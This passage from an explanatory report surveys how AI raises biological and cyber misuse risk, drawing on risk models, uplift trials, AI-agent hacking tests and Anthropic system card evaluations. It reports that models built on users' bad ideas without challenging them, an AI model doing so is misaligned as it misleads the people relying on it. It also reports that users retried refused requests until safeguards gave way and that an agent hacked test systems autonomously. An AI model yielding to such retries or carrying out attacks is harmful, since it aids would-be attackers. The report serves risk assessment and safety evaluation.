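Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many people without doctorates will try once they learn that AI makes success more likely. If they were no more willing to try than before, the table's figures would give a yearly chance of about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1. The rates of success and of trying interact strongly in Righetti's own tests. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of trying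 to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

Would-be attackers' tendency to give up limits how much an AI coach can achieve. Righetti estimates that about half of them quit each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8 percent of those who put in a month would last a year. In a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters, the median estimate was that a STEM graduate would have a 0.8 percent chance of making a virus after three months of effort and a 7 percent chance after twelve. AI that helps only after a year of practice would reach few would-be attackers. To make much difference overall, it would have to work within three to six months.

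In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The number of people able to make a virus stays at about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because a successful attack kills four times as many people on average. So even among lone attackers, most of the added risk can come from attacks being more harmful.

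Six subject specialists and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent in the first scenario. The similarity to Righetti's result is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had already read a draft of the reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to Righetti's. Some of the reviewers' 90 percent ranges did not overlap.

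The model also leaves out states and large groups, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. The model gives some reason to think that, among people acting alone, STEM graduates add more risk than specialists, but it can't show whether either group adds more than a government weapons program would.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime has more recorded attacks to learn from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers attackers of every level, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. They built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes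 per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars.

The team first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports, past cases and a specialist's review. They divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Help across many steps therefore raises the overall chance far more than help with one. In a five-step attack with a 50 percent chance at each step, the attacker succeeds 3 percent of the time. Making one step certain increases this to 6 percent, while raising the chance at every step to 80 percent increases it to 33 percent.

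To estimate how AI changes the risk, the team used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. They discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took so long that they covered only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight risk models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range of expected yearly losses.

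With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, partly because AI could already write personalized emails and research the victims. Murray and colleagues otherwise found no clear link between an attacker's level and the uplift, and none of the four factors was consistently the main cause.

This is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter. The models differ in target and method as well as attacker, so those differences could hide a real effect of skill. The results are also multiples of each model's own baseline, so a large multiple for amateur phishing may add fewer dollars of damage than a small one for attacks on power stations.

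The simulated specialists are another weakness. On the ransomware model, the only one people also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. The results for the two models in which losses fell, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, also look doubtful. Claude reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, so they left out rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average loss.

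Murray and colleagues also tested whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets by comparing models of the same attacker targeting small and large victims. In the ransomware models, more criminals attacked small companies, with little change for large ones. In the infrastructure models, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, although successful attacks on large facilities increased less.

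Measuring risk as a multiple of the baseline doesn't work for true newcomers, because their baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which doesn't happen without AI. The analyst has to estimate the number of attacks with AI directly, with no past attacks to start from.

### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | What supports it in biology | What supports it in cyberattacks |
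|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant skills | Counts of US degrees, extrapolated to the world | Sparse, because attackers hide their organizations |
| Share who would try | Mostly a guess from a few cases and comparisons with other violence | Recorded attacks, with failed and unreported ones often missing |
| Success without AI | Expert opinion, with strong disagreement | Threat reports and expert opinion, with little data on single steps |
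| Success with AI | Supposed in Righetti's scenarios, though trials can measure part of it | Expert and simulated opinion, linked to test scores |
| Harm of a success | Records of natural epidemics, though the chance of starting one is largely a guess | Reported losses, with the rare catastrophes poorly known |

Intent is probably the worst of these. Righetti based the estimate partly on how often Americans have plotted to kill their president, reasoning that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common worldwide once unreported cases are included. Public records can be badly incomplete. They list only about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

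*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked quantities in which each one's probability depends on those that lead to it. These networks can't replace missing data, but they can keep the guesses visible. An analyst can enter a new test result or incident and see how the estimated risk changes. The links also help when several inputs change together, as when easier success attracts more people to try. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. Even so, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-wrote, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. It also remains hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

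An analyst can still test how secure a ranking is by finding the input value that would reverse it. In Righetti's first scenario, STEM graduates add more risk than biologists with doctorates. The ranking would reverse if about 1.7 per million of those biologists tried each year instead of 0.3. Righetti's 90 percent range for that rate is 0.03 to 3, so even with this model, an analyst can't tell which group adds more risk.

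## How to test whether AI enables newcomers

Researchers can measure, rather than guess, two of the inputs in Righetti's model: a beginner's chance of success without AI and with it. To do this, they run a randomized uplift trial on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. They recruit people who lack the relevant skill, randomly choose who may use AI, and compare the two groups' success rates. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better at teaching themselves, and would have done better anyway.

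### Designing the trial

The nonprofit Active Site, which measures what AI can do in biology, ran such a trial in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) defined a novice as an adult with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so they were closer to the STEM graduates in Righetti's model than to the general public.

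Other researchers set a minimum level of training as well as a maximum. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested how well 527 non-experts could plan, on paper, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in a subject like microbiology but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. A minimum excludes people who would fail with or without AI. This makes an effect easier to find, but the result doesn't carry over to the people excluded.

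Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, videos, online textbooks and discussion forums, but did not let them post questions or message anyone. They blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had all the same resources plus AI. This comparison suits a question about AI as a whole. An analyst judging one new model would want controls who could use the older models that everyone already has, and would probably find a smaller gain. None of the trials described here had such a group.

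Researchers should fix the endpoint, the outcome they score, before they see any results, and the people judging the work shouldn't know which group it came from. Active Site's main endpoint required a participant to complete all three core tasks. Failing any one of them would stop a real attempt, so this endpoint is close to what an analyst wants to know. But few beginners get that far, which leaves little to compare. Scoring each step yields much more data, but a participant can complete most of the steps without producing a virus.

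The last choice is the number of participants, which determines the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the controls and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with 75 people per group would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6 percent of the controls completed the tasks. From that rate, doubling the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) raises the success rate to about 12 percent, and a trial of this size would detect that increase only 36 percent of the time. Tripling the odds raises the success rate to about 17.5 percent, which the trial would detect 73 percent of the time. Active Site's trial would therefore have missed a gain of 10 percentage points, the size in Righetti's first scenario, more than a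 quarter of the time.

Smaller studies are even weaker. The American research organization RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found no significant difference. A study with only 15 teams could have detected only a very large difference.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

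The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of practice in using AI, but no instructions for the tasks. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics. The models available at the start included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, near the end.

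Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. An analyst using the risk formula should enter that whole range instead of "no effect".

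Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

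None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for cell growing came close. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

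The clearest sign that AI helped comes from the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 of them, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. In a separate model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

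The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, but harder in that they had only about 156 hours and could not study at home.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, seems to differ, stating that novices in AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model to consult. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gave neither the number of participants nor a baseline, so we can't tell whether the novices needed AI, and five of Active Site's controls completed the core tasks with only the internet. Persistence may also explain why some novices both used the model more and succeeded more often.

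#### What forecasters expected

While Active Site's results were still secret, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

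After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A major outbreak meant one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeed with AI and 5 percent without. The median estimate then rose to 0.7 percent, only a little more than double the initial 0.3 percent, even though AI made success in the imagined trial five times as likely. One reason may be that the definition of an outbreak included accidental releases, which don't depend on what novices can do.

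#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Observers disagreed about why success rates were low. Some thought people lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes only from practice, and expected this barrier to keep protecting the public as AI improves. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* supports the second view, at least in part. For this November 2026 paper, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND, reanalyzed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which participants planned on a computer and then carried out at the bench. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis credited 56 of those with requesting the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed, so hands-on skill looked like the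 main obstacle. But many had requested several options and then used a wrong combination. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was 41 percent among those 29, compared with 21 percent among the original 56.

Suppose better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had then done as well at the bench as the 29. About 25 would have succeeded, or 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the controls. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, and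 those predictions now look low.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is an unreliable safeguard. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the controls learned to grow cells in a few weeks, though the researchers had expected inexperience to make this hard. But only 12 percent produced a virus without AI, so not every task is as easy to learn.

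### Answers and plans on a screen

Novices gain much more from AI when the task stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets of test tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The team came mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. The models were again from mid-2025, mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude.

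Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. The gain is still large, but novices with AI got most of the answers wrong.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 28 percent and the experts 22 percent. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison shows what AI can add for a beginner with plenty of time, but not that the beginner has become an expert.

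The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, they scored 49 percent alone and 25 percent with a novice. The clearest exception was a set of very hard short questions called Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted online, which makes that result hard to trust.

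AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. Novices scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, the measured uplift can depend heavily on what researchers give both groups at the start.

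UK AISI found a similar gain in a written task. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet.

#### Amazon's test of attack plans

In a trial that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, 527 participants wrote full attack plans instead of answering questions. The trial used one unreleased model, and most participants wrote as a lone attacker with $7,500. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had involved AI.

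The first of three groups wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. The second group planned only without AI, and the third only with it. This let the researchers test separately whether AI helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve an existing one. But no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time to work on them.

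Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by requiring an effect in both comparisons. They also decided in advance that uplift would count as *material* only if, on at least one measure, the difference was too large to explain easily by chance, after correcting for the number of measures tested, and was at least a tenth of the scale. The size requirement matters because a large enough trial can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter in practice.

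Only radiological weapons met the standard. The chemical results show why a control group is useful. Specialists judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's or better in 69 percent of the chemical cases, yet the plans people made with the model were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. A company that looked only at the model's output would have wrongly concluded that it gave material uplift for chemical weapons. After the trial, Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and a second round of tests no longer found material uplift for radiological weapons.

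### Hacking with advice and with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated cyberattacks, each a chain of challenges. Half of them could consult AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

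Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. This fits the idea that AI helps the least skilled most, but the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. The 157 participants were split by both skill and access to AI, so the groups were small and even an 18-point gap could be due to chance. Novices who finished an attack were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times, but these differences could also be due to chance.

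*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up published four weeks after the May 2026 results, tested Claude Code on the same challenges. Claude Code is an agent that can run commands on a computer by itself. Using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in less than an hour, while the human participants had been given up to eight hours. The whole exercise cost under $20. The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they otherwise stepped in only when a process got stuck. An analyst who had seen only the May results might have concluded that AI did little for unskilled hackers.

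The follow-up had no novices and no control group, so it wasn't a second trial. RAND's own staff operated the agent, and a real beginner would still have to install it, though a chatbot can help with that. In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target. These limitations do little to restore confidence in the earlier result. If the user only has to install a program and type a plain request, lack of skill can't be much of an obstacle.

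The follow-up did not measure how often such attacks would work against a real organization, because the simulated targets were vulnerable systems with nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are becoming too easy to be useful and that future ones need defenders who can notice an intrusion and respond.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who did what | Newest AI models | Result |
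|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices worked in a laboratory | June to August 2025 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices solved problems on a computer | Mid-2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| UK AISI | Non-experts wrote a protocol | October 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts wrote attack plans | One unreleased model | Material uplift for one type of weapon in four |
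| Aguirre and colleagues | People hacked with AI advice | August 2025 | Mostly no significant uplift |
| Sperisen and colleagues | An AI agent hacked by itself | Early 2026 | Every challenge solved within an hour |

Results differ most visibly between written and physical tasks. Models of about the same age raised the odds of writing a feasible protocol nearly fivefold but had no detectable effect on finishing the work in a laboratory. A model can write most of an answer itself, so a written test partly measures the model's knowledge rather than what the person has learned to do. Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to put into text. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

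But written tests don't always show a large gain. Amazon's participants also wrote plans, and they showed little meaningful gain for three of the four types of weapon. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, scored answers to hard questions, many of which have correct answers that are difficult to find with a search engine. A plan built from public information leaves less room for AI to improve on what people can find on the internet.

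The important change between the two RAND studies was probably that the AI went from adviser to agent. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when it has failed, while an agent does all three. But Sperisen and colleagues also used newer models than the human participants had, so their result can't show how much came from using an agent and how much from better models. An analyst can update the estimate for hacking without separating the two. Separating them matters more for biology, where someone still has to do the bench work.

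Motivation is harder to reproduce. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and on average they came to 37 of the 39 sessions. But in Righetti's model, most would-be attackers give up. If AI's main effect is to keep people going, a trial that pays everyone to stay will miss much of it. There may be a sign of this effect in the hacking trial, where novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this *onboarding*, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skill and the will to continue. However, someone intent on mass murder may need less encouragement than a student paid to take part in a trial.

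People also differ in how well they use AI. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to ask what went wrong. Unlike in the UK institute's findings, using AI more did not predict success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI saw it make mistakes and came to think that it helped them less. The controls faced the same difficulties without seeing those mistakes, and grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

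Safeguards affected some studies and not others. Active Site had them switched off. In RAND's hacking trial, half the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those needed three or more further attempts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 percent gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. This measure is weak because people don't write down every refusal, but it suggests the protections on biology questions in mid-2025 stopped few users.

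### Keeping up with new models

Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. The testing organization METR, whose staff helped run the trial, published lessons from it, mostly about this problem. Companies usually have only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a laboratory trial. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests, which companies can repeat for each model, predict what people can really do.

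The trial's $1.9 million cost is manageable and is less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. Once participants are in place, letting them use an additional model costs little.

METR's proposal assumes that a company can respond to a bad result. If a model runs on the company's own servers and a trial after release shows that it helps novices too much, the company can tighten its safeguards. But the company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a trial of that model after release comes too late. Even for models they host, METR advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

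## How to test whether AI strengthens experts, groups and states

Even with two large novice trials a year, companies could learn of a risk too late if trained people benefit from each new model first. There is a good argument that they do, because using an AI adviser well requires asking the right questions and noticing wrong answers, and training in the field makes both easier. A new model should therefore help a biologist who lacks one technique before it helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory. By the time novices start to succeed in trials, people with partial skills may have spent a year or more using earlier models to get past whatever was stopping them. On this view, expert gains are a *leading indicator* of novice gains, meaning that they appear earlier and help predict them.

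Testing the argument requires putting experts and less trained people through the same trial, which few researchers have done. In January 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work on tasks related to creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts' larger gain fits the argument, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's hacking trial is weak evidence against the argument, since novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack, though perhaps by chance.

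Reports from specialists are also mixed. In chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model, although non-experts also did better than with the internet alone. But several specialists who tried an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, independently told Anthropic that it helped most where they knew least. One cautioned that people may just be bad at spotting errors outside their own field. Both findings could be right if AI helps most when a trained person moves into a neighboring specialty. Mid-tier actors would then gain first, rather than leading experts, who can already do most known tasks. An early-warning test therefore has to use tasks slightly harder than participants can do unaided.

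The argument is weaker for hacking, because an agent that carries out the whole attack leaves little for an expert user to add, so experts may have only a very short head start. Nobody has measured that head start in hacking or biology, and a lead of a few weeks would be of little use to a company that needs months to build good filters. Experts could also gain first without adding the most risk, as Righetti's model showed.

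### Comparing experts with themselves

Active Site could recruit 153 novices because almost any student qualified, and people with no laboratory experience start from roughly the same level. Experts are harder to recruit because they are scarce and busy, and they differ from one another far more than novices do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, but if one group happens to include more of the professors, the difference between the groups will be weak evidence of AI's effect.

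A *crossover* design avoids most of this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Every participant does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. Half start with AI and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

The advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose a participant's score is the sum of four things: the person's skill, the difficulty of the task, the effect of AI, and luck. Subtracting one of a person's scores from the other cancels out the skill. Say that skill varies among biologists with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck with a standard deviation of 10. (The numbers are illustrative.) If 24 biologists split into two groups of 12, the standard error of the estimated AI effect, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

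√(2 × (20² + 10²) / 12) ≈ 9 points

If all 24 work under both conditions, it falls to

√(2 × 10² / 24) ≈ 3 points

An ordinary trial would need about 240 biologists to be as precise as the crossover trial. A crossover helps more when participants differ more in skill, so it suits experts better than novices.

The design can understate how much AI helps, because someone who starts with AI may learn a method from it and use that method again in the second task, without AI. Even if the two tasks are equally hard for most people, one may also be easier for a specialist who did it recently. Researchers can reduce this second problem by randomly choosing which task each person does with AI.

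Trials of experts also need a different endpoint. A trial of novices can count how many succeed, but most experts would succeed without AI, so counting only successes would miss the effect of a model that halves the time they take. Speed, quality and the hardest task completed are better measures. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial comparing trained biologists with and without AI. The available evidence comes from question-answering tests and written plans.

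### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most widely cited evidence compares experts with AI models rather than testing experts who have access to one. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, contains 322 multiple-choice questions written with the help of 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that many of the questions came from practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and that the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. A typical question describes or shows an experiment that has gone wrong and asks why. Several of the listed answers may be correct, and a participant scores only by picking every correct one.

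The virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, excluding any they had written or reviewed. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 45 percent, better than 95 percent of the experts. Teams of experts reached only about 40 percent, Moulange told 80,000 Hours.

Newer models score higher, but recent progress has been slow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in April 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on a slightly updated version of the test, compared with 59 percent for the older Mythos 5. SecureBio has since found that an unreleased model beat every other model it had tested. Still, scores this close together suggest that the test no longer separates the best models very well.

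An AI model's score doesn't measure uplift, because no virologist used the model. It does show room for uplift even within an expert's own specialty, since an adviser who gets 58 percent of such questions right could help someone who gets 22 percent. But novices in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored only 28 percent on this test with models from about the time of o3, so they missed many of the correct answers the models could have given. Experts might miss fewer because they can recognize a good answer, but they might also overrule a correct one.

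The test also covers only the part of practical skill that people can put into words or pictures. Moulange thinks the test disproves the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, but acknowledges that it can't measure how well someone handles a pipette.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic releases each major model with a *system card*, a document that describes how the company tested the model. The cards contain the largest public series of tests on people with doctorates. Most of these tests use a version of the model without safeguards, so the results reflect the model's capabilities rather than what the public can get from it.

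In the trial for Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, biologists with no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
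| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet. But the control group had just six people, and users of the newer Opus 4.6 did a full point worse than users of Opus 4.5, perhaps partly because they had three days for the task instead of four. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore hard to interpret. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures that someone would have had to find and fix before the procedure could work.

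The last row fits poorly with the leading-indicator argument, because the model did about as well without a biologist as with one. If trained people could get much more out of the model than it produces alone, their protocols should have been clearly better. Five agent runs are too few to settle this, and the trial had no novices for comparison. But the result suggests that the model's ability may matter more than the user's for written plans, much as it does with hacking agents.

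#### Generalists against specialists

In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 differently, by pairing each of six PhD biologists with a person skilled in using AI. The teams worked on a beneficial task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

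If a microbiologist with AI can match a world expert in a neighboring field, a mid-tier group that wants to build a weapon can choose from thousands of possible recruits instead of a handful.

The evidence for such a large conclusion is thin, though. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have beaten the generalists without it. The graders also estimated the time savings rather than measuring them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. They noticed, for instance, that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

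The November exercise for Mythos 5.2 used two new tasks, one of them about *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so AI has sped up the writing of plans much more than it has made them practical.

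#### What the specialists thought

Anthropic also asks specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defense to develop catastrophic scenarios with each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model helped no more than a textbook or a simple search, and a 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating from biologists was 2 for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. No specialist has yet given a 4. Ratings vary widely. Of three chemists who tried Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, replacing one could change the overall impression.

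The specialists' complaints have been more consistent than their scores. They say the models favor complicated designs over simple ones that are more likely to work, build on a user's bad idea without challenging it, and state guesses as confidently as facts. Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, while others build on them. This observation is the best evidence in the system cards that expertise still matters.

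Anthropic concluded from these weaknesses that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon, and reached the same conclusion in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this is probably right, but objects that the conclusion relies too much on a few people's subjective judgments and that no third party checked it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had already blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

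### How long a hacking task AI can finish

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Its *time horizon* is the longest task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80 percent. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It then calculates the time horizon from a model's success rates on the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

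AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how quickly this figure has grown. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

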